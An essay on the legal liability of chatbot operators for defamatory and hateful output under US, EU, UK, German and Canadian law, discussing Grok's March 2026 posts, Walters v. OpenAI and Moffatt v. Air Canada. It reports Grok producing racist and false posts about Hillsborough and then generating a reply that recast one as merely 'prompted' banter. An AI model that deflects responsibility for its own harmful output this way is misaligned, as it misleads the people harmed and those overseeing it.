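Operators of websites faced conflicting speech laws long before language models. In 2000 two French organizations sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. A Paris court ordered the company to block French users' access to these items. Experts told the court that Yahoo could recognize about 70% of users in France by their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked people to state their nationality. In January 2001 Yahoo banned such items from its auctions for everyone, though it said the ruling was not the reason.

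An operator can block statements by country, so that people see only what their own law allows, or apply the strictest rule everywhere. Twitter introduced a way to hide individual posts by country in 2012 and first used it that October, against the account of a neo-Nazi group in Germany.

An operator can block a stored reply in one country by marking the text as unavailable there, but it has to filter each newly generated reply under the right law. The system estimates the user's country from the IP address, selects a written policy for that country, and has a classifier check the reply against it. Public posts like Grok's can be read outside the user's country, so the system has to check them against the law of every country where people might read them, or hide them from readers in those where they fail.

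An invented example shows how the drawbacks differ. A chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies, and 2,000 of them insult some head of state. Users in countries that punish such insults receive 20,000 of the replies, including 40 of the insults. The operator's filter catches 95% of insults and wrongly blocks 2% of other replies.

| | Filter used everywhere | Filter used only where insults are illegal |
|---|---|---|
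| Illegal insults blocked | 38 | 38 |
| Lawful insults blocked | 1,862 | 0 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 19,960 | 399 |

The worldwide filter blocks no more illegal insults than the local one, but it blocks 21,822 lawful replies, compared with 399 for the local filter. Blocking by country looks far better on these figures.

The table leaves out the work of running the local filter. Somebody must write a policy for each country, follow changes in its law and test the classifier in its languages. A large company can afford this, but a hobbyist with a hand-written bot cannot. Some users will seem to be in the wrong country because they are traveling or use a service that hides their location. People can also send a reply across a border, for example in a screenshot from New York to Bangkok.

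Following every local law also creates a moral problem, because the operator will help some governments silence their critics. If a chatbot refuses to tell a Turkish student whether Erdoğan has weakened the courts but answers a student in Canada frankly, the operator has denied the information to the person who needs it more. If the operator doesn't comply, the government may block the whole service, and the Turkish student would also lose the chatbot's help with subjects like chemistry.

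One strict rule for all countries works best for Holocaust denial. A ban takes almost nothing away from honest users, because a historian, a novelist or a pupil can still get an explanation of what deniers claim, and nobody needs a chatbot to assert it as fact. OpenAI's worldwide ban on hateful content probably covers most cases already, without reference to French law. The same approach would be absurd for insults to rulers, because a chatbot that serves Thailand would then have to refuse jokes about kings to users everywhere.

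A strict rule is sometimes impossible because two countries forbid opposite statements. In 2015 Cyprus made it a crime to deny the Armenian genocide. Turkey has a law against insulting the nation, and in 2005 prosecutors used it to charge the novelist Orhan Pamuk for saying that a million Armenians had died at Turkish hands. The case was later dropped. A single worldwide answer that satisfied both governments would have to avoid the question, so a pupil in Nicosia or Istanbul who asked what happened to the Armenians in 1915 would learn nothing.

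## Legal protection for content written by others

A company whose chatbot makes an unlawful statement may escape liability by showing that someone else supplied the words. The United States and the European Union both have such a rule. Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit and later added duties of its own. Lawmakers wrote these rules for message boards, auction sites and social networks. They work fairly well for a bot that repeats what its users taught it, but they are much harder to apply to a bot that writes whatever its users ask for.

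### Grok's posts of March 2026

Over the weekend of March 7 and 8, 2026, Grok answered users' requests on X with racist and abusive posts. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that it falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them. Other posts abused Islam and Hinduism in profane and racist terms. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough* (Vurley, 2026) reports that Grok also mocked the Munich air disaster, in which eight Manchester United players died in 1958, and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota. Both clubs demanded that X remove the posts, and X began an investigation.

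LBC reports that when users complained about the Hillsborough post, Grok generated a reply calling it a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". That reply doesn't commit anyone at X to this defence, but a company could similarly argue in court that the user chose the subject and tone and the chatbot only followed the user's instructions.

Grok, however, generated the sentences itself. A user who asks for vulgar banter about Liverpool has not necessarily asked it to blame the fans for the Hillsborough deaths, a claim that an inquest jury rejected in 2016.

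### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of material that comes from "another information content provider". If a man defames his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue him but not Meta, which owns Facebook. The protection covers most civil claims and state crimes, but not federal crimes, intellectual property or certain claims about sex trafficking.

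Section 230 matters only when somebody has a legal claim. American law lets people insult a religion or all the supporters of a football club, so X would hardly need Section 230 for the posts of March 2026. X would need that protection if Grok had falsely accused a fan, by name, of crushing people to death. The fan could sue for defamation, and the court would have to decide whose accusation it was.

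An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a 2025 ruling that applied this definition to LiveRamp, which compiled and sold dossiers on people. The court treated LiveRamp as a provider of the dossiers, though much of the information in them came from elsewhere. The words "in part" matter for chatbots because they allow one sentence to have several providers.

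Nearly every service changes its users' text in some way, such as by choosing the font, so courts need a way to decide how much involvement should end a service's legal protection. Many ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the text unlawful. The test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for people seeking someone to share a home. Daily Journal explains that the site lost its protection for questions that required users to disclose protected characteristics, such as their sex, by choosing from a menu of answers. The site kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked, even though some had used it to rule out people of particular races, because the site had not asked them to discriminate there.

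### How the four kinds of reply would fare

Section 230 does not protect an operator whose own botmaster wrote the reply, so Microsoft could not have used it to defend what its Santa chatbot said to children. The case is less clear for a bot built on ALICE, because its operator could fairly argue that Wallace and his volunteers were the providers of the replies it took from them.

A chatbot company has the strongest claim to protection when its bot repeats, word for word, a reply that a user taught it. Suppose an American pupil teaches SimSimi to say that a named classmate steals from lockers. The pupil provided the accusation and SimSimi stored it, much as Facebook stores a post. SimSimi would probably keep its protection even if the classmate's mother complained and the company did nothing. Goldman's *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* reports such a result in a case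 against X, where the judge called it "immaterial" whether the plaintiff had told the company that a post was harmful.

SimSimi's loose matching makes this less certain. Suppose a pupil teaches it to answer "Who is the prettiest girl in school?" with "Ava, obviously." If another pupil asks who the biggest thief in school is and gets the same answer, the reply calls Ava a thief, though no user taught the bot to say that. The company would point out that courts usually treat automatic selection as neutral. Ava could cite a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression. She would also have a good argument under the material contribution test, since only the bot's pairing of that answer with the new question makes the words defamatory.

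The author must also have provided the words for others to read. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a case about an email newsletter whose operator had selected and lightly edited someone else's defamatory message. It held that he could claim protection if he had reason to think the author meant the message for publication. SimSimi's teachers mean their replies for other people. Scatter Lab would have had trouble with this condition in an American court, because the young women whose KakaoTalk messages Luda repeated did not mean them for publication.

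With a user-made character, the platform's legal protection can change from one line to the next. If an author gives a character the name of a local councillor and a greeting that boasts about taking bribes, the platform only displays the author's text. But if a visitor asks who paid the bribes, the model might invent a builder and a sum of money. The platform's model supplied those defamatory details, so the platform is at least partly responsible for creating them.

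When the operator's own bot generates a reply, no outside author has written the bot's character, so only the user who asked for the reply could be the other provider.

### Whether a prompt makes the user the author

The argument against protecting the companies is that a language model generates words the user did not supply, and the company controls the model. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law doesn't protect such output, according to Reason. So does the law professor Eugene Volokh, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). An operator also shapes the reply through its system prompt. In July 2025 xAI had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people, an instruction that is hard to describe as neutral.

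The companies' best answer is that a model writes only when somebody asks it to. Grok would also have written a respectful tribute to the 97 dead if a user had requested one. In the Roommates.com case, the judges remarked that an ordinary search engine contributes nothing to discrimination when somebody searches for a white roommate. On this view, Grok is a more elaborate search engine, and the person who types the request is responsible for the output.

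How far this works depends on how much the user supplied. Consider three requests about a named steward at a football ground:

1. "Post this exactly: he was drunk on duty."
2. "He was drunk on duty. Put that into formal English."
3. "Write something vicious about him."

In the first example, the user supplied everything. In the second, the model wrote the sentence but the user supplied the accusation, so a court might find that the model added nothing unlawful. In the third, if the model makes up the story about drink, the accusation comes from the model. Based on what Grok wrote about them, the requests of March 2026 were closest to the third example.

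The companies' argument also has a gap, which the second and third requests make clear. Even if the user was an author, the company may have been one too, because a model that drafts an advertisement has written it, unlike a search engine that only finds one. The definition covers anyone responsible "in part", so a court can hold the user responsible for asking for the text and the company responsible for writing it.

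xAI has described its users as the creators when that was convenient. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, note that most earlier laws penalized the people who used such tools and not the makers. xAI sued to overturn the ban, and its complaint called Grok's output "images and videos that users create". Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) turns this phrase against the company. If users do the creating, the state argues, xAI isn't speaking and has no free-speech rights of its own to defend.

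The case concerns images, but a company would face the same difficulty with text. The more a reply counts as the user's speech, the stronger the company's claim under Section 230 and the weaker its claim that the First Amendment protects the reply as the company's own speech. A company could make the two arguments about different kinds of output, but would struggle to make both about the same post. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the judge refused in September to suspend the ban and left the First Amendment question for later.

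### American rulings and bills

The most useful American ruling on this question so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors sued over fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and pictures from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to apply Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the text "without the inspiration from the scammers", but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, takes this to mean that Section 230 may not cover new material that a model generates, as opposed to words it copies from a user or a source.

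On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs claimed that Meta's algorithms had spread the swindlers' advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them, and Section 230 barred that claim. Applied to chatbots, the two rulings would protect a company whose bot chooses among replies that users taught it, but not one whose bot composes its own.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, and in June he dismissed their case because federal securities law barred it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call his reasoning unprecedented and note that it concerned text the user's prompt had not explicitly requested. A court could therefore accept his reasoning and still protect a reply to the second request about the steward.

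Some companies have not tried to use Section 230. Character.AI had not claimed it in a suit over its chatbot, according to an interview in Fortune (2025). Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the three arguments Google made for dismissing a defamation suit over its AI's statements, and Section 230 is not among them. This suggests that the companies' lawyers think the argument is weak, though they may also have wanted to avoid a ruling that would bind them in later cases.

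Plaintiffs try to avoid talking about publication. *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a class action over Grok's sexualized images, refers to Grok as xAI's "product", and in 2025 a Florida court let people sue over Character.AI's app as a defective product. If the defect is in the software's design, it matters less who provided a particular sentence.

Companies that Section 230 protects may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Meta could not appeal immediately when a lower court refused to dismiss claims under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can get them dismissed. Meta can afford this, but a hobbyist whose bot repeats what visitors teach it may settle even a weak claim because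 fighting it costs too much.

Members of Congress have proposed settling the question through legislation. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but when he tried to pass it without a vote, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they do over defective products. That December Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 entirely after two years. Unlike Hawley's 2023 bill, repeal would also remove the protection for message boards, restaurant reviews and replies that users taught a chatbot.

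### The European hosting rule

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 limits the liability of hosts, which are services that store information provided by a user at that user's request. A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, provided that it removes the content promptly once it finds out. To be protected from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that would make the illegality apparent.

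Anyone can give a host that knowledge by sending a notice that explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact location. The host then counts as knowing about the content if a careful reader could see that it was illegal without a detailed legal analysis. A reply that denies the Holocaust would easily meet this test. An accusation that a named landlord cheats his tenants might not, because it could be true.

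SimSimi fits the definition of a host because it stores replies that its users write. An older version of the same European rule applied in 2017, when the Irish mother complained about what the bot said about her daughter. If the comments were unlawful and she identified them clearly, the company could no longer claim that it didn't know about them. SimSimi told her to wait 15 days, which is hard to call prompt when children were reading the insults every evening.

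The location of a stored pair is easy to give, but a private chat is harder to locate because it has no public address. Removing one pair also doesn't stop the pupil from teaching the chatbot the insult again. In 2019 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful statement, and versions with essentially the same meaning. Such an order would help the girl more than a notice, but her family would have to go to court to get one.

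For insults about private people, the hosting rule may no longer be the operator's main concern. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, a Romanian company, over a false advertisement that somebody had posted on its website. The advertisement offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia took it down within an hour of her complaint. The court held that the company had its own duties under data protection law, including checking advertisements with sensitive data before they appeared, and could not use the hosting rule to avoid them. The case was about an online marketplace, but a reply that a user taught a chatbot about a named girl's sex life contains the same sort of data.

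### Selecting, ranking and rewriting

A European host loses its protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that eBay would play such a role if it helped sellers improve the presentation of particular offers or promoted them. But in 2021 the court ruled that YouTube did not lose protection merely because it automatically indexed videos, offered a search function and recommended videos to viewers.

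SimSimi's program selects replies much as YouTube selects recommendations. No employee reviews the reply, and the program cannot determine whether it is lawful. SimSimi therefore probably remains a host for the text users taught it, although selecting a reply can create an accusation that no user made, as in the example of Ava.

An operator that rewrites user text has a weaker claim to protection. The statement is still the user's if the software only corrects spelling. But if a language model rewrites user-taught replies to make them funnier, and turns "He never pays his staff" into a story about forged payslips, no user provided the allegation of forgery. The same reasoning applies to user-made characters. The user asked the platform to store a description and a greeting, but did not provide the lines that the model writes later.

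In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich treated one of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, as Google's own content, partly because it made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). The order is temporary, and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Still, it is easier to argue that a summary of other people's web pages is other people's content than to argue the same of Grok's remarks about Hillsborough.

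X could also argue that Grok's account is just another user, since it stores Grok's posts as it stores everyone else's. The Digital Services Act rules out this argument where the user acts under the service's authority or control. X and xAI belong to the same group of companies, and xAI writes Grok's instructions, so X would find it very hard to show that Grok is independent of it. Even if a court accepted the argument, complaints that identified the posts would still have obliged X to remove any that were clearly illegal.

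### What the Commission has done about Grok

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, doesn't need to settle who wrote Grok's posts. X and other platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if the company would not be liable for any single post.

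After Grok's Auschwitz post in November 2025, the Commission said it was in contact with X about the chatbot. On January 8, 2026, during the scandal over sexualized images, it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On January 26 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, including the spread of illegal content. It also extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

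The Commission began its inquiry before the posts of March 2026 and was mainly concerned with sexualized images, but the question it asked applies equally to racist text. X knew from July 2025 that users could get Grok to abuse Jews in public, so a regulator can reasonably ask what the company did to prevent users from doing the same to Muslims and Hindus eight months later. While French prosecutors must find a person who intended a particular sentence, the Commission can look at the company's precautions as a whole.

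### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain still has the older European hosting rule, in regulations from 2002. The Online Safety Act 2023 adds duties for services on which users can encounter content from other users. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, reduce it, and take such content down swiftly when they become aware of it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases, it can ask a court to block the service.

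In November 2024 Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots, after users had made characters that imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. If people can create a character and share it with others, Ofcom treats all of the character's output as user-generated content, including text the model generates. Calling Otto's insults the work of his author would help the platform avoid liability in the United States, but in Britain it makes the platform responsible for managing them.

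SimSimi falls under the Act for a simpler reason, because its users read what other users taught it. A scripted bot like Kuki mostly falls outside the Act. So do many chatbots that generate replies, if they talk to each user alone, don't search the web and can't produce pornography. This gap affected Ofcom's work on Grok. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the sexualized images, but said it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating them.

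The gap does not cover the posts of March 2026, which appeared on a social network. LBC reports that a government spokesperson told Sky News the Act regulates "AI services including chatbots that enable users to share content". To escape the Act, X would have to argue that Grok's posts are the company's own content and not its users', and it would then give up the defence that users were to blame. However, the Act counts text that a user produces with an automated tool as the user's, which fits someone who asks Grok for a post.

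Ofcom would still have to consider whether the posts were illegal. Grok generated a claim that the Hillsborough post was not hate speech because British law doesn't protect football fans as a group. The claim is right about group protection, but the Crown Prosecution Service has used general public order law, which doesn't require a protected group, to prosecute fans who mocked Hillsborough at matches. The posts about Islam and Hinduism concerned a protected trait, though the offence of stirring up religious hatred requires threatening words and intent.

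Parliament foresaw that intent would be hard to establish when a bot produces a text, so the Act requires the service to consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. With Grok, this could be someone at xAI, who probably didn't know about the post, or arguably the user, who knew about it because they had requested it. The choice between them could decide whether X had to treat the post as illegal.

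In February 2026 the government announced that it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content, and proposed doing so through its Crime and Policing Bill. The duties would then apply whether or not a bot's users can see one another's content, so a company would have to manage the risk of an unlawful reply in a private chat as well as in a public post.

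| Text | Section 230 | EU hosting rule | Online Safety Act before the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted reply by the operator's botmaster | No protection | No protection | Mostly outside the Act |
| Taught reply, repeated word for word | Protected | Protected until the operator knows | Regulated as user content |
| Greeting written by a character's author | Protected | Protected until the operator knows | Regulated if the character is shared |
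| Line that a model writes for that character | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Regulated if the character is shared |
| Generated reply from the operator's own bot | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Depends on what the service lets users do |

### When an operator reads what users write

Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies could moderate without fear of liability for users' posts. In 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it acted like a publisher when it removed offensive posts. Section 230 reversed this rule, which had made it safer to remove nothing, and added a separate protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 ruling that X did not lose its protection by moderating posts with generative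 AI.

Suppose a supervisor reviewing replies that users taught a chatbot finds one that says a named landlord beats immigrants who fall behind with the rent. If she leaves it in, an American operator normally keeps its protection, since the words are still the user's. If she adds that he uses a dog chain, the operator has contributed that detail itself, and the protection may not cover it. She can safely approve, reject or trim replies, but not make their accusations worse.

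In the EU, the operator can lose its protection if the supervisor's reading makes it aware of illegal content. However, under the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor everything. But once the supervisor has seen a reply that is plainly illegal, the operator must remove it promptly. She can tell at once that a denial of the Holocaust is false, but she may not be able to tell whether the accusation in the landlord example is.

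The labels that SimSimi collects from its users raise the question of how much the company knows about illegal content. Offensive text isn't necessarily illegal, so the labels don't amount to knowledge of a crime, and neither does a general awareness that a quarter of the replies are offensive. But if all ten labelers had objected to a sentence calling for attacks on a minority, the company would have trouble explaining why nobody at SimSimi looked at it.

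A company cannot safely leave content review to software and then plead ignorance. In *Bouck*, Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, so no employee had seen them. Judge Seeborg found this "confounding" and refused to let Meta claim ignorance because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman complains, with some justice, that Seeborg never worked out when a machine can be said to know something. If a classifier's score counts as knowledge, scanning every reply would give an operator far more knowledge than scanning none.

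British law gives website operators less reason to avoid checking what users post. Under the Defamation Act 2013, an operator doesn't lose its main defence merely because it moderates users' posts. Under the Online Safety Act, a service that never checks for illegal content may be breaching its duties, so not knowing about such content can be as legally risky as knowing about it.

Fear of losing legal protection is a poor reason not to check generated replies. Grok's operator probably had no hosting protection for the Hillsborough post, so it would have lost no protection by having a person or a classifier check the post before it appeared. Records of such checks could become evidence of what the company knew, but only about the posts it let through.

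## Disclaimers, terms of service and civil claims

Legislators provide hosting protection, but operators also try to limit their liability through warnings and contracts. Some put a one-sentence warning in an app store, while others require every user to accept long terms of service. These measures can protect an operator against claims by users, but they offer much less protection against claims by other people whom the bot insults.

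### What operators tell their users

Cleverbot's operator warns in Apple's app store that the bot "may even say things you find inappropriate" and that use is "at your own risk". Parents have to decide whether their children should have access.

In the Windows app store, SimSimi's makers describe the bot's replies as "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer", according to Dodd's *The digital playground bully*. This is more a claim about authorship than a warning, and its legal value depends mostly on hosting protection. The makers add that "some abusers" are getting the bot to use nasty words. That could count against them, because an operator that has publicly described a problem can't easily argue later that it was unforeseeable.

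Under Character.AI's terms, users acknowledge that the company does not screen content in advance and that chats may be "inaccurate or offensive", according to ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer*. They also agree to bear all the risks of using that content. ConductAtlas records that the contract limits the company's total liability to a user to $100 or whatever the user has paid, whichever is greater. Terms.Law (2026), a website that publishes automated reviews of contracts, adds that users have one year to bring a claim. They must also go to individual arbitration instead of court, with a few exceptions, unless they opt out within 30 days.

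Quora, which runs Poe, says in its terms that it "takes no responsibility for your bots" (quoted in ConductAtlas, *Quora takes no responsibility for user bots*, 2026). According to ConductAtlas, people who create bots on Poe must ensure that the bots obey the law and the policies of the companies whose models power them. This is a demanding requirement, because creators control a bot's instructions but not its model.

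ConductAtlas' *Poe Terms of Service* (2026) reports that Quora limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid each service $10 a month for two years could therefore claim up to $240 from Character.AI but only $120 from Poe. A user who had paid neither could claim up to $100 from Character.AI and nothing from Poe.

### A warning, an exclusion and an indemnity

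Suppose the character based on a bribe-taking councillor tells a visitor that the money came from a real builder, who has never bribed anyone.

A warning tells users beforehand that a chatbot's reply may be wrong or offensive. Users don't have to agree to it, because it works by changing what a sensible reader believes about the reply. But it affects only people who know about it. If a user posts a screenshot of the reply, most people who see it will never have read Character.AI's terms.

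An exclusion of liability in the terms of service limits what a user can claim from the company that runs the chatbot. If a user believes the chatbot's story about his builder, cancels the building contract and loses his deposit, he can claim no more from the company than those terms allow.

An indemnity is a promise by the user to pay the company's losses. Character.AI's indemnity covers "any and all losses" relating to a person's use of the service, including lawyers' fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad User Indemnification Including Death*. Suppose the builder sues the company and wins $50,000, and the company spends another $100,000 on lawyers. The company could demand $150,000 from the visitor or from the character's author. It would owe either of them only $100 if they had used the service for free. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification* recorded a similar clause in Poe's terms in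 May 2026.

None of this binds the builder, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and he may never have heard of Character.AI. The Irish girl whom SimSimi insulted had not agreed to anything either. An indemnity doesn't stop the builder from suing; it settles who bears the cost if the company has to pay him. A warning can still weaken his case indirectly, because a false story does less damage if its readers don't believe it.

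The terms of service may not bind every user. Courts in many countries let children out of most contracts, which matters for bots that are popular in schools. In the European Union, a seriously unfair standard term does not bind a consumer, and Britain has a similar rule. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the user can pay.

### Victims who have accounts

A person harmed by a chatbot may also be a user of it. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI, saying that Grok had created sexual images of her without her consent. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by bringing her case in New York. She called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court to dismiss it.

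The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported a similar dispute in another lawsuit against xAI. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that xAI had not shown that their clients agreed to its terms and had not produced a screenshot of the sign-up screen. One plaintiff had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future versions. However, three judges in the same district had enforced X's clause sending disputes to Texas. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on whether updated terms bind existing users.

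This kind of clause determines where a victim can sue, not whether the company is liable. But if courts enforce it, someone could have to travel to Texas to sue over a post that a stranger requested, because they have an old X account.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading civil cases about chatbots concern false statements of fact, not slurs. A member of a large ethnic or religious group usually can't sue for defamation over an insult to the whole group, because the words don't single out that person. The rulings therefore apply most directly when a chatbot generates a false statement about a particular person or organization.

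In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

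Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons for the ruling:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as stating actual facts about Walters.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it met the stricter standard of fault that applies when a public figure sues.
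3. He had not shown any damage for which he could recover money.

The warnings mainly supported the first reason. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The warnings helped OpenAI because Riehl, the only known reader, had seen them and was sceptical. They did not bind Walters, who had agreed to nothing.

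For this reason, the ruling offers little protection to the operator of a bot that posts in public. If Grok accuses a man of theft in front of a million people, many will not know its terms of service, and some will believe the accusation. Warnings about accuracy are also irrelevant to pure abuse. A warning that the bot might be offensive does not make a post calling Islam filth any less insulting to a Muslim who reads it.

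Tedone, writing a year later, mentions no appeal. She thinks the court's view of the reader will be harder to defend as people come to rely on AI in their work. She suggests that a case with the same facts might fail in England for a different reason. A claimant there must show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult if only one person read the statement and did not believe it.

### The Hamburg and Munich orders

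On August 6, 2025, a Grok reply to a German user on X listed organizations as heavily dependent on state funding. The reply included Campact, a campaigning association, and described it as getting a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked a court to stop xAI from repeating the claim.

Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) granted a temporary injunction against xAI on September 23 without an oral hearing. xAI had the chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the statement. They saw no reason to think that X's users discount a statement because Grok made it. They reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight, since Grok presents them as based on facts. They also held that xAI, which ran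 the account, had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction.

The order is provisional and could change after a fuller hearing with evidence from xAI. Obeying it is harder than deleting a post because xAI has to stop Grok from making the same claim again.

When somebody searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, the summary in Google's AI Overviews stated that the shop was known for dubious practices. Google argued in court that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. In May 2026, the Munich judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally excuse the person who made it (LG München I, 2026). They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

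The summary carried no notice that it might be unreliable, so a company that displays a prominent warning beside each answer might still avoid liability under the ruling. But if the company tells readers not to believe its answers, it has little reason to offer them.

German law explains much of the contrast with Georgia. Cason considered how a reader in Riehl's position would understand the text, while the Hamburg judges considered an average reader of a public post. Walters also sought damages, for which he had to prove fault. Campact and the publishers sought injunctions, which don't require fault under German law. A warning that defeats a claim for damages may therefore not prevent an injunction.

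### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a customer who believed a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications made after the journey. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

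Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages.

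Air Canada also relied on its contract but never produced the relevant terms, so Rivers found this defence unproven. The case therefore doesn't show whether a well-written exclusion would have protected the airline. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions.

Still, the reasoning applies to any bot that a company runs on its own website. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers decided the case without knowing whether an employee had written the reply or a language model had generated it. If the pizza company's bot told a customer that the company didn't deliver to immigrants, Rivers would probably reject the defence that the company wasn't responsible for what its bot said.

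### A settlement without a ruling

Some of the most serious claims end before a court rules on them. According to Terms.Law, a January 2026 court filing showed that Character.AI's company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The parties in four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas also settled. The terms are secret, and a settlement is not an admission of liability. No court decided whether the warnings and limits in Character.AI's contract would have protected it, but the $100 limit evidently did not end the claims.

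### xAI sues a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, relying on its terms of service. Police had arrested Harwood, a South Carolina man, in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first by an AI company against its own user for allegedly generating explicit material.

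xAI's theory has two parts. The first is an ordinary breach of contract. xAI forbids users to undress real people in images or to sexualize children, and it alleges that Harwood used Grok to do both. The second part relies on an indemnity. Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, quotes the clause, which makes users pay for claims "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service or their "Outputs". xAI wants Harwood to cover what lawsuits by his alleged victims may cost it. It also seeks unspecified damages, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports.

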